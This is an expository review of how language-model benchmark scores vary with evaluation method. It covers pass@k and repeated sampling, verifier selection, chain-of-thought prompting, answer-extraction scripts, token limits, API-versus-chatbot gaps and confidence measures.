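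Repeated attempts can also exaggerate a model's ability on open-ended questions if there are few possible answers to guess from. Dragoi and colleagues used a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but guessing at random among those 30 values would solve 97% of the problems within 100 attempts.

### Getting the right answer out of the pile

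A correct answer among ten attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of evidence on how to allocate computing power, recommends measuring three things separately: coverage (another name for pass@k), how often the selector picks a correct answer when there is one, and the accuracy of the system's final answers. The third is the product of the first two.

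Majority voting needs only the samples. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced it for chains of thought in 2022 as self-consistency, which raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 points over a single greedy chain. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often. If the right answer has a 60% chance per sample and one wrong answer has the other 40%, a vote is right 65% of the time with 3 samples, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101. If the two chances are swapped, the same votes are right 35%, 25% and 2% of the time.

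Voting stops improving while pass@k keeps rising because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand samples raises pass@k but won't win a vote. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Pass@k rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. When they instead picked one answer by voting or with a reward model, the largest improvement from any method over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

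Repeated attempts are more useful when a program can check the answer. Brown and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct try to repair real software faults from SWE-bench Lite. The share it fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the 43% of the best single-attempt system of the time. But the checker was the benchmark's own test suite, and a programmer with an unsolved fault doesn't usually have tests written to accept the right repair. For that programmer, the 56% is closer to the result of oracle selection than to what a working tool would achieve.

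Test suites can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same code. In CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, the tests rejected at least one supposedly correct solution for 35 of the 122 problems they could check. Accepting wrong solutions, by contrast, inflates pass@k. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a task to write a fast routine for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue. One submission took a shortcut for 2×2 matrices that fails when the entries differ enormously in size. It passed because the benchmark's correctness tests used only one ordinary matrix of each size and its speed test didn't check the answers. Sun and colleagues' checker tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the submission failed. Oracle selection would have counted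 this submission as a success, and more attempts give such submissions more chances to pass.

When no program can check the work, another model can judge it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare attempts in pairs and score each on a 20-point scale. It averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probabilities Gemini gave them, so that near-equal attempts didn't tie. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) instead simulated an imperfect checker. It sampled 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions from a model of about one billion parameters, graded them with a perfect checker, and then flipped a set share of the verdicts at random. The last column below shows what share of the gap between one attempt and oracle selection each method recovered.

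| Test and selection method | One attempt | Selected answer | Oracle selection | Distance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, vote over 32 | 20.9% | 45.5% | 77.2% | 44% |
| GSM8K, checker wrong 10% of the time | 20.9% | 53.1% | 77.2% | 57% |
| GSM8K, checker wrong 30% of the time | 20.9% | 28.7% | 77.2% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5, model picks from 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
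| SWE-bench Verified, three models, model picks from 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

A checker that is right 90% of the time can still approve more wrong answers than right ones when right answers are rare. Suppose 2 of the 32 samples for a question are correct. On average, the checker approves 1.8 of the correct answers and 3 of the 30 wrong ones, so an approved answer is right less than 40% of the time. At a 30% error rate, it approves about 1.4 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and the chance drops to about 13%. Large values of k add questions whose right answers are rare, and these questions require a more accurate checker.

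The candidates in the table's last row came from three different models. The best of these models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% alone, so the selector gained only 1.4 points over using that model. In the last two rows, an additional model chose among the candidates, so the gain isn't due to the tested weights alone.

Better methods of selecting among attempts are possible. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Sun and colleagues recorded five attempts at each of 89 tasks. At least one attempt passed on 86 tasks. Their checker, which lists a task's requirements and runs programs to test each one, was credited with selecting a passing attempt on 80 tasks, against 74 for Kwok and colleagues' method using the same underlying model. All five attempts passed on 50 tasks, so selection mattered only on the 36 with mixed results, where the score was 30 against 24. Sun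 and colleagues give credit when a passing attempt ties for first place, which slightly inflates the result because a user would still have to break the tie.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combine many unreliable judges. Their program estimates how reliable each judge is, largely from the pattern of agreement among them, plus known answers to about 1% of the questions. The combined judges beat majority voting by 13.5% on average but still fell short of oracle selection.

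Selection can fail for reasons that no better selector would fix. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) examined CodeT, which uses model-written tests to pick among 500 programs. CodeT reached 26.3% on LiveCodeBench, while the best possible use of the same test results would have reached 34.0%. No selector could exceed that using those results alone, because right and wrong programs often behave identically on the tests, and for some tasks none of the 500 programs is right. More attempts can even do harm. The review of computing budgets notes that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that a flawed reward model scores highly.

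### The Capability Frontier

The largest claim about hidden performance comes from Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, whose subtitle says that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. They ran 21 models ten times on every question of 16 benchmarks and compared each benchmark's best single model with an ideal system that draws on all of them:

| System | Average accuracy | Average cut in error rate |
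|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | – |
| Best model for each question, chosen in advance | 88.8% | 54% |
| One answer from all 21 models, perfect judge | 91.7% | 66% |
| Ten answers from all 21 models, perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% |

These figures pool many models, so they are weak evidence of how much a greedy attempt understates what any one model can do. The second row assumes that each model's true chance of answering each question correctly is already known. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that the last two rows assume a free judge that never errs. The last row counts a question as solved if any of 210 answers is right. The abstract describes the gains as coming at matched cost, but by the paper's own figures this system costs about 55 times as much as the best single model, excluding the judge.

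The 82% is also an average of percentage cuts in error, which gives great weight to tests where models already scored close to 100%. Going from 97.4% to 100% on a set of Python problems counts as a 100% cut. Average accuracy rose by 12.8 points, which removes 73% of the average error. Guessing can also inflate the results. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, taking one answer from each of the 21 models was enough for a perfect score, but 21 random guesses per question would be expected to score 99.8% by the same measure.

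The paper's more lasting contribution may be its treatment of the bias that comes from picking the best-scoring model and reporting its score. Suppose 21 models each have exactly a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and each makes ten attempts. Through luck alone, the best of them will get an average of 7.9 right. Reporting that model's score would overstate its chance of success by an average of 29 percentage points, and on ten more attempts it would fall back to around 50%. This bias, which decision theorists call the optimiser's curse, grows with the number of models and shrinks with the number of attempts.

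Fowler and colleagues correct for it in two ways. One recomputes the inflated score with different numbers of attempts G, fits a curve that falls towards a limit roughly as

score(G) = α + β·G^(−λ),

and reports α, the value the curve approaches with unlimited attempts. (With only ten attempts this simple curve fits badly, so in practice they use a smoother version.) The other fits a statistical model in which every question has a difficulty and a topic and every language model has an aptitude for each topic. It then picks the best model by its fitted chance of success instead of its raw score, which evens out lucky streaks. The correction lowered the average only from 89.4% to 88.8%, but on BigCodeBench, a programming test, the score fell from 53.6% to 49.1%. A perfect judge who sees the finished answers doesn't need this correction, because a lucky right answer is still a right answer.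 Someone choosing a model beforehand can't count on the luck.

### What twenty misses can rule out

A run of misses can show less than it seems to. When a model fails n times in a row, the largest per-attempt chance of success p still compatible with that result at the usual 95% level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This limit is about 14% after 20 misses and 31% after eight, the most that *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) allows. That paper describes pass@k as a direct test of whether a correct reasoning path exists anywhere in what the model might write. A hit does show that some path leads to the right answer, but eight misses are far from showing that none does. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 misses.

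Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, looked at what lies behind such misses. They gave six open models definitions and asked for the word, once with greedy decoding and 20 times by sampling at temperature 1. The models missed 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones in all 21 attempts. Xia and colleagues then tried most of the missed words again with 20 fresh samples, and separately with 20 samples plus a hint, the word's first letter in English or first character in Chinese:

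| Second round of 20 samples | English words recovered | Chinese words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The first row shows that 21 misses didn't prove the model couldn't produce the words, but also that most of them were very unlikely to appear in any one sample. If every missed English word had the same chance of appearing, a recovery rate of 11.2% would imply a chance of about 0.6% per sample, far below the upper limit of 14% set by the misses alone.

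In the second row, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21 when asked to name the belief that countries should run their foreign relations independently. When told that the word begins with "u", it wrote "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. Twenty more samples without the hint never produced that word. So sampling more from one prompt can miss knowledge that a small change to the prompt brings out.

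The first-letter hint gives away part of the answer, so a model might search for any word that fits both the letter and the definition. Xia and colleagues tested this by giving models the first letter of a real but wrong word. The models produced that word less often than they produced the right word when given its first letter, which suggests that the hint doesn't fully explain the correct answers. But the researchers say their controls can't fully separate remembering from searching. The effect may also not extend far beyond vocabulary. On 300 facts of other kinds, the same sort of hint recovered only 2.0%.

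### Whether pass@k measures capability

Much of the argument over pass@k is about whether reinforcement learning, which improves single-attempt accuracy, teaches models to solve anything new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out the reasoning that if training raises single-attempt accuracy but not pass@k at large k, it has only made the model more likely to write what it could already write.

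*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for this use of the measure. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues argue that greedy and average scores describe typical behaviour and can miss problems a model is able to solve with more tries.

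Code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base models also gained from repeated attempts on coding problems. In mathematics, where a correct final answer can be a guess, the reasoning was checked by hand on GSM8K questions that the base model got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 questions, at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning, as did 5 of 6 similarly hard AIME problems. Brown and colleagues had earlier graded 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct GSM8K answers and found sound reasoning in over 90%. These samples are small, but lucky guessing wouldn't produce sound reasoning on 24 of 25 questions.

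The opposing case is that pass@k ignores reliability. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of questions a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, and prove that pass@k is a weighted average of it:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

At k = 1, the score weights every success-rate threshold equally, so it equals average accuracy. At k = 128, half the weight falls on thresholds below about 0.5%, so the score depends mostly on how many questions the model solves once in a few hundred tries. Raising the threshold can reverse a ranking. On one set of unfamiliar probability problems, the model before reinforcement learning was well ahead at very large k, but the share of problems it solved often enough to count fell sharply once the threshold reached 2.5%. Across five tasks, it solved 1.1% of problems at least 80% of the time, compared with 12.0% for a version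 trained with a common reinforcement learning method.

Results from Brown and colleagues' smallest models also give reason for doubt. Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, but no Pythia model of any size solved any CodeContests problem with the same number of attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training. They may be right, but a short numerical answer can also come up by chance in 10,000 attempts, while a working program almost certainly won't. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 for this sort of reason.

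One proposed compromise, CoT-Pass@k, counts a correct answer only if another model approves the reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three such judges by damaging 720 correct solutions. When they changed one number in the middle of the reasoning but kept the final answer, the judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the undamaged ones. The verdicts of the two larger judges depended mostly on whether the final answer was right and matched the working. The third, which the metric was designed around, also accepted most wrong answers, so none of the three can replace the hand checks by Yue and colleagues.

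The two sides disagree less about the data than about whether solving a problem once in several hundred tries counts as being able to solve it. It counts for someone who can easily check each attempt, but not for someone who asks once and has to trust the reply. A programmer with thorough tests can throw away 200 failures and keep the one success, and so can an attacker who sees at once whether a break-in worked. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to look for the limits of reasoning, not to judge practical usefulness, and their evidence supports that use on problems whose answers are hard to guess.

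Even with repeated attempts, the measured limit depends partly on the test protocol. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the number of tokens a model could write per attempt, pass@64 changed by more than fifty points with the weights unchanged.

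## How the prompt and the reading of the answer change the score

A model can lose the point for the kinetic energy question (2 kg at 3 m/s, answer C, 9 J) in several ways. It may reply "B" at once without working anything out. It may do the calculation correctly but run out of tokens, or finish with "9 J" when the test requires a letter. Or it may write "The answer is **C**", with asterisks for bold type, and the scoring script may not find the letter. Only the model that replied "B" failed to solve the problem. In the other cases, a longer token limit or a better script would recover the point.

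### What written reasoning adds

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If its first token has to be the answer, it must do all the arithmetic before writing that token. If it writes out the steps, each intermediate result becomes part of the text, and the model can use it in later steps.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples in front of each question. With this prompt, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K, ahead of a version of GPT-3 that had extra training and a separate checker. Later that year, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima (2022) showed that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer, without any examples, substantially raised scores on arithmetic, symbolic puzzles and logic.

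Chain of thought helps mainly on symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of results with and without it from 110 papers. It added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without. They also tested 14 models themselves. On MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response.

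MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU, has more questions that need calculation. Wang and colleagues found that chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from 87.2% to 88.7% on MMLU, but from 53.5% to 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. Llama-3-8B lost 3.9 points on MMLU when it used chain of thought. Asking for direct answers therefore understates ability very little on a test of factual knowledge, but on MMLU-Pro it lowered GPT-4o's score by about a quarter relative to chain of thought.

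Models trained to reason still score higher when they reason before answering. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five such models on MMLU. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B rose from 78.4% to 82.1%, and a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output rose from 53.0% to 64.8%. But the method of reading the answer also changed. Jo and colleagues scored the direct answers by the probability of each option, but searched the reasoning text for a letter. When they used a better method to read the same reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 87.1%, a gain of 8.7 points rather than 3.7.

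### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Measuring what reasoning adds requires a score without it, but many models reason even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent this. They then tested 36 models under three conditions: a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, a prompt asking for only the final answer, and a forced direct answer, in which they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after 16 more tokens.

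The most accurate model, Qwen4-Max, ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 problems from MATH-500, its chain-of-thought answers scored 2.7 points higher than its requested answers and 16.0 points higher than its forced answers. The gap was smaller for requested answers because 79% of them ran past 16 tokens, and every long answer that Ariel and colleagues sampled from this model contained a reasoning step.

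If long answers score like chain of thought and short ones like forced answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers,

where w is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 they measured. The formula worked less well for some other tests, partly because a long answer may just restate the question. Cutting a model off after 16 tokens may also disturb it in ways that have nothing to do with reasoning, so the 16.0 could be somewhat too high.

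Both figures are valid. A user who would otherwise ask Qwen4-Max for the answer alone gains 2.7 points, while 16.0 points is closer to how much written reasoning helps the model. But the choice of baseline matters when comparing models. Across 29 smaller models, switching the baseline reversed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five. Even with the instruction "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a third of answers were still long.

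The flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off. Answering without reasoning is therefore seldom why such a model loses points on a zero-shot test. The token limit and the way the answer is read are more likely causes.

### A base model's next token

Base models haven't been trained to answer questions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that testers therefore shouldn't treat a base model's next token as its attempt at a right answer. The model has learned to continue text plausibly, and a wrong answer can be a plausible continuation. For example, a textbook may print a question, give a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. A base model prompted with a question and "Answer:" might likewise write "C" as the start of "C. The answer is incorrect because..." A tester who reads only the letter would mark the model wrong, even though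 the full continuation would have identified C as incorrect.

Chan and colleagues argue that even high-quality training text contains wrong answers, because good teaching material includes errors on purpose. In one public training collection, they found passages demonstrating a common mistake in supply-and-demand analysis and a faulty solution to a probability problem. This responds to the objection that developers choose high-quality text, which mostly contains right answers, so a plausible answer should usually be correct.

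A right answer can be accidental too. Earlier research found that a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary" by finding the names and suppressing the one that has already been repeated. The same mechanism would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C", because A and B have each appeared more than once. The model would then reach the valid conclusion without using logic.

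The argument is strong against claims of the form "language models can't reason about X" that rest on base models' next tokens. It fits Wang and Zhou's finding that PaLM-2 Large immediately answered $60 to the glasses problem but worked out $64 when its response began differently. The argument is weaker against a base model's success on long problems, because a full and correct solution shows that the weights can produce one, whatever the training objective was. Worked examples also reduce the ambiguity, because after five questions with right answers, a sixth right answer is the natural continuation.

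### Where worked examples help and where they hurt

For models that already follow instructions, worked examples can get in the way. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K with greedy decoding. They varied the number of examples from one to sixteen, and the best scores were:

| Model | Human-written examples | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Model's own solutions as examples |
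|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 74.2% | 83.8% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.6% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.3% | 67.3% | 81.4% | 84.4% |

Mathstral, which its developer trained specifically for mathematics, lost almost ten points when given human solutions to imitate. Examples in its own style did not cause such a loss, so it probably came from the style of the human examples rather than the presence of examples. Llama, the least specialised of the three models, often stated an answer before justifying it. Examples raised its score a lot, but so did one sentence asking it to think. Pushkin and colleagues cite a loss of about five points for Qwen from human-written examples, but their own results include a run with four examples that scored 87.6%, a loss of one point.

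*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports much the same for other strong models and concludes that examples in the prompt mainly teach the format of the answer. On simple logic tasks in *Absurd World* (2026), examples lowered the score of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 100% to between 88% and 98%.

Examples still help when a task is unfamiliar or its conventions are unclear. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), sixteen examples raised GPT-4o's score from 52.17% to 73.52% on specialist questions about images of materials, though Qwen2.5-VL-32B did worse with examples. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) covers general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". People can reasonably disagree about what follows from these statements, and examples show which reading is scored as correct. Adding examples raised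 GPT-4o's score by 16.27 points but lowered Claude 3 Opus's by 6.81. These are all older models, and their results vary too much to support a general rule.

The measured effect of examples also depends on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues showed models five GSM8K questions with answers but no working. This lowered accuracy by an average of 5.67 points compared with asking for a direct answer, but raised it by 2.87 points compared with forcing one. The examples led the models to stop reasoning, and the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

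Examples in the prompt can also inflate scores. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built a test of 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and one arbitrarily marked correct. Guessing should score 25%. With five examples in the prompt, some models scored above 95%, because the researchers had deliberately put the right answer in the same position in the examples and the test questions, and the models chose that position. Ordinary benchmarks mix the positions, so examples should inflate their scores far less.

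Wording alone has a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that scores typically varied by 4 to 5 points on MMLU, and by up to 11. On MMLU-Pro, scores varied by about 2 points, and by at most 3.74.

### How the MMLU-Pro script handles an unreadable answer

In MMLU-Pro, 83% of questions have ten options, and the average is 9.47. Wang and colleagues chose five worked examples for each of its 14 subject areas. These examples also show the model the closing phrase that the script searches for, so a tester who removes them to get a zero-shot score removes that demonstration too.

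The script looks first for "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter, and picks an option at random if both searches fail. "The answer is (C)" matches the first search. "The answer is **C**" and "The answer is option C" don't, because something other than a bracket comes before the letter, and they fail the second search because they have no colon.

Suppose a model truly solves 85% of the questions, but the script can't read 30% of its responses. If a is the true accuracy, u the unreadable share and g the chance that a random pick is right, then

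score = (1 − u) × a + u × g.

With ten options, g is 0.10, so a model that is right 85% of the time scores 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.625, or 62.5%. If the script marked unreadable responses wrong, as Inspect's pattern rule does, the model would get 59.5%. That score is lower, but the tester could count the unreadable responses, which can't be done when they are replaced with random picks that look like any other answer in the results.

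This calculation assumes that unreadable responses are right as often as readable ones. They may not be, since hard questions produce long, messy responses. The model would score 73% if all its wrong answers were among the unreadable 30%, and 58% if every unreadable response were correct. A tester who knows only the score and the share of unreadable responses can't work out the true accuracy without reading some of those responses.

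The problem isn't always this large. When experts reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, they attributed 5% to the model choosing no option and 1% to the script that extracts answers. Together, these account for less than two points of the total score. *GTA* (2026), a benchmark of problems about networks, allowed models up to 8,192 tokens per response. Only 1.2% of responses hit the limit and 0.8% had no readable answer, far too few to explain the differences between the systems it compared.

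### Responses that end too early

A tight token limit lowers scores most on problems that need long solutions, so it distorts comparisons between subjects. Yang (2026) set a limit of 2,048 tokens for every test in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*. On MATH, 49 of 450 responses from Qwen models and 5 of 300 from DeepSeek models ended without a final answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, all 750 responses included one.

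In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), 65% of responses on MMLU hit the length limit. The script failed to find an answer letter in only 5.4% to 12.4% of responses, depending on the model, so it still found one in most of those that were cut off. But a letter in an unfinished response may be one the model was only considering. The smallest model had the highest failure rate, so the chosen limit made the gap between small and large models look wider than it was. The paper recommends setting limits so that fewer than 5% of responses hit them.

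Raising the token limit won't let every response finish. Jo and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens, and 2.8% to 6.8% of responses still contained unfinished reasoning, mainly because the model had started repeating itself.

### Correct answers that the script misreads

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) report the broadest measurement of reading errors. They ran 36 models on 15 benchmarks, zero-shot, with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,048 tokens. They prompted each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. They scored the responses with a conventional script and then had another language model judge whether each answer was correct. Human raters agreed with that judge 97.5% of the time.

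The script found no answer at all in over 60% of Llama-3-70B's responses to open-ended mathematics problems, and in about 20% of Qwen3-32B's. On multiple-choice questions, medium and large models often had failure rates close to zero. But finding an answer is only half the job, because the script must also match it to the key. It can fail to see that "2.00" and "2$" are the same amount, or that a long sentence contains the right name. The table splits the lost points between the two kinds of error:

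| Model and type of question | Points lost | No answer found | Answer found but not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, open-ended mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, open-ended mathematics | 15.2 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, multiple choice | 23.3 | 0.9 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B, questions about a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |

These errors don't cancel out when testers compare models, because they affect some models more than others. Gemma-3-27B lost nothing on multiple choice, but the errors moved Qwen3-32B down almost 18 places in the multiple-choice ranking of 36 models. The 85% example is also only a guide. In mathematics, over 60% of Llama-3-70B's responses were unreadable to the script, but this lowered the model's score by 29 points, so fewer than half of the unreadable answers can have been right.

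Jo and colleagues kept the responses fixed and changed only the rule for finding the letter. Their MMLU-Pro scores were:

| How the letter is found | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase such as "The answer is" | 15.3% | 13.0% | 6.8% |
| Option in brackets near the end | 47.2% | 47.1% | 38.0% |
| Last single capital letter | 66.8% | 63.4% | 42.2% |
| Many variants of "the answer is" | 68.4% | 65.2% | 37.6% |
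| lm-evaluation-harness's own MMLU-Pro rule | 72.1% | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| Model restates its answer | 77.0% | 72.6% | 43.6% |

When the prompt was also changed to ask for a set answer format, Qwen3-32B scored 52.6%. Few testers would accept a score of 15.3% from a good model without checking the log files, so the five-point gap between the built-in rule and the last row is a fairer estimate of what a careful tester might miss than the full range from 15.3% to 77.0%.

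In the last row, the model gets its own reasoning back, followed by the word "Answer:", and gives a short reply. This extra call could in principle let the model solve the problem again. To test this, Jo and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, which could hardly have solved the questions itself, restate Qwen3-32B's answers on MMLU. The score was 86.9%, against 87.1% when Qwen3-32B restated its own answers, so nearly all the improvement came from reading the answers properly. Any method that asks a model again can raise the score in the same way, whether or not the model reasons better the second time.

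Errors in reading a model's answers can also look like learning. When Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one worked example, a script that expected the example's answer format scored its solutions at 3.0%. The same solutions scored 86.9% when the model was asked to state its final number. As the number of examples rose to sixteen, the script's score climbed to 81.1%, while the score based on stated numbers fell slightly to 84.5%. The model was learning from the examples where to put the number, but the script's results alone would suggest that it was learning mathematics.

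Shorter responses are easier for a scoring script to read, which can inflate the score of any method that makes models write less. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, gives an extreme case in which Claude Sonnet appeared to gain 5 points on CommonsenseQA, but the script had been able to read only 3.7% of its normal responses. The study therefore reports a gain only if the script can read at least 95% of the normal responses, and 45 of the 80 combinations of model, test and condition failed that requirement.

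Some benchmarks' scoring scripts don't match the instructions in their prompts. In CTI-Bench, a cybersecurity test, the prompt asks for a severity code on the last line, but the script takes the last code anywhere in the response. According to *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the two rules disagree in 30.4% of the cases where at least one of them finds a code. The same audit includes a run in which Gemma-4 produced two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. Its accuracy is 100% if unreadable answers are excluded and 0.2% if they are counted as wrong.

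A mismatch between the reasoning and the final answer can come from the model rather than the script. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of basic tasks, a judge model examined 132 failures on simple text procedures. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Marking these as failures was correct, because a user who read only the last line would have got the wrong answer.

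### API scores and chatbot scores

Most testers send their prompts through an API, the interface companies provide for programs, while most people use the same companies' chatbots. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They used nine benchmarks and repeated every question five times. All seven systems scored lower as chatbots, by 3.4 points on average. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower as a chatbot on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

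Misreading can't explain this gap, since the same procedure read both sets of responses and found an answer 99.9% of the time. The researchers also couldn't close the gap by changing the API settings. Adding published versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions only changed its average size from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore which side was ahead, and they cover only five of the systems.) Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning didn't reliably narrow the gap.

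The order of the systems changed too. The rank correlation between API and chatbot scores, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.52. On MMLU it was 0.11, but the API scores were all between about 92% and 96%, so small differences could easily change the order.

For someone choosing a chatbot, an API score therefore slightly overstates the performance they will get, and a small lead in it means almost nothing. The gap is harder to interpret for any one set of weights, because the companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the chatbot. Some of the 3.4 points may come from comparing two different models.

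## Measuring a model's uncertainty about its answer

A second attempt can raise the score only on questions the model got wrong the first time. A tester with the answer key can identify those questions, but anyone without it has to look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output.

### Entropy and top-option probability

When a model spreads its probability over the options of a multiple-choice question, the simplest measure of certainty is the top-option probability, the probability of its preferred answer. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

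H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy, H, is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n options are equally likely. The maximum is 1.39 nats for four options and 2.30 for ten. Normalised entropy is H / ln n, which lies between 0 and 1.

The three measures can disagree about which answer is the most doubtful:

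| Probabilities | Options | Top-option probability | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.7, and 0.033 for each of nine others | 10 | 0.70 | 1.27 | 0.55 |
| 0.5, 0.5, and 0 for eight others | 10 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The first two rows have the same top-option probability, but the second has much higher entropy. Normalising the entropy reverses their order, because the first row's 0.80 nats is a large share of the maximum for three options. The even split between two options has the lowest top-option probability of the three rows, yet it is the most certain by both raw and normalised entropy.

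The top option's probability is a more direct measure than entropy of how likely that option is to be right. If the probabilities can be trusted, the answer in the last row is wrong half the time and the other two 30% of the time. Entropy adds information about the other options, such as whether there is one strong alternative or many weak ones. Normalising entropy changes the ranking only when questions have different numbers of options, as in MMLU-Pro, where about a sixth of questions have a different number from the rest.

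### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence measure is calibrated if answers with 70% confidence turn out to be right about 70% of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Discrimination is the ability to rank wrong answers as less certain than right ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

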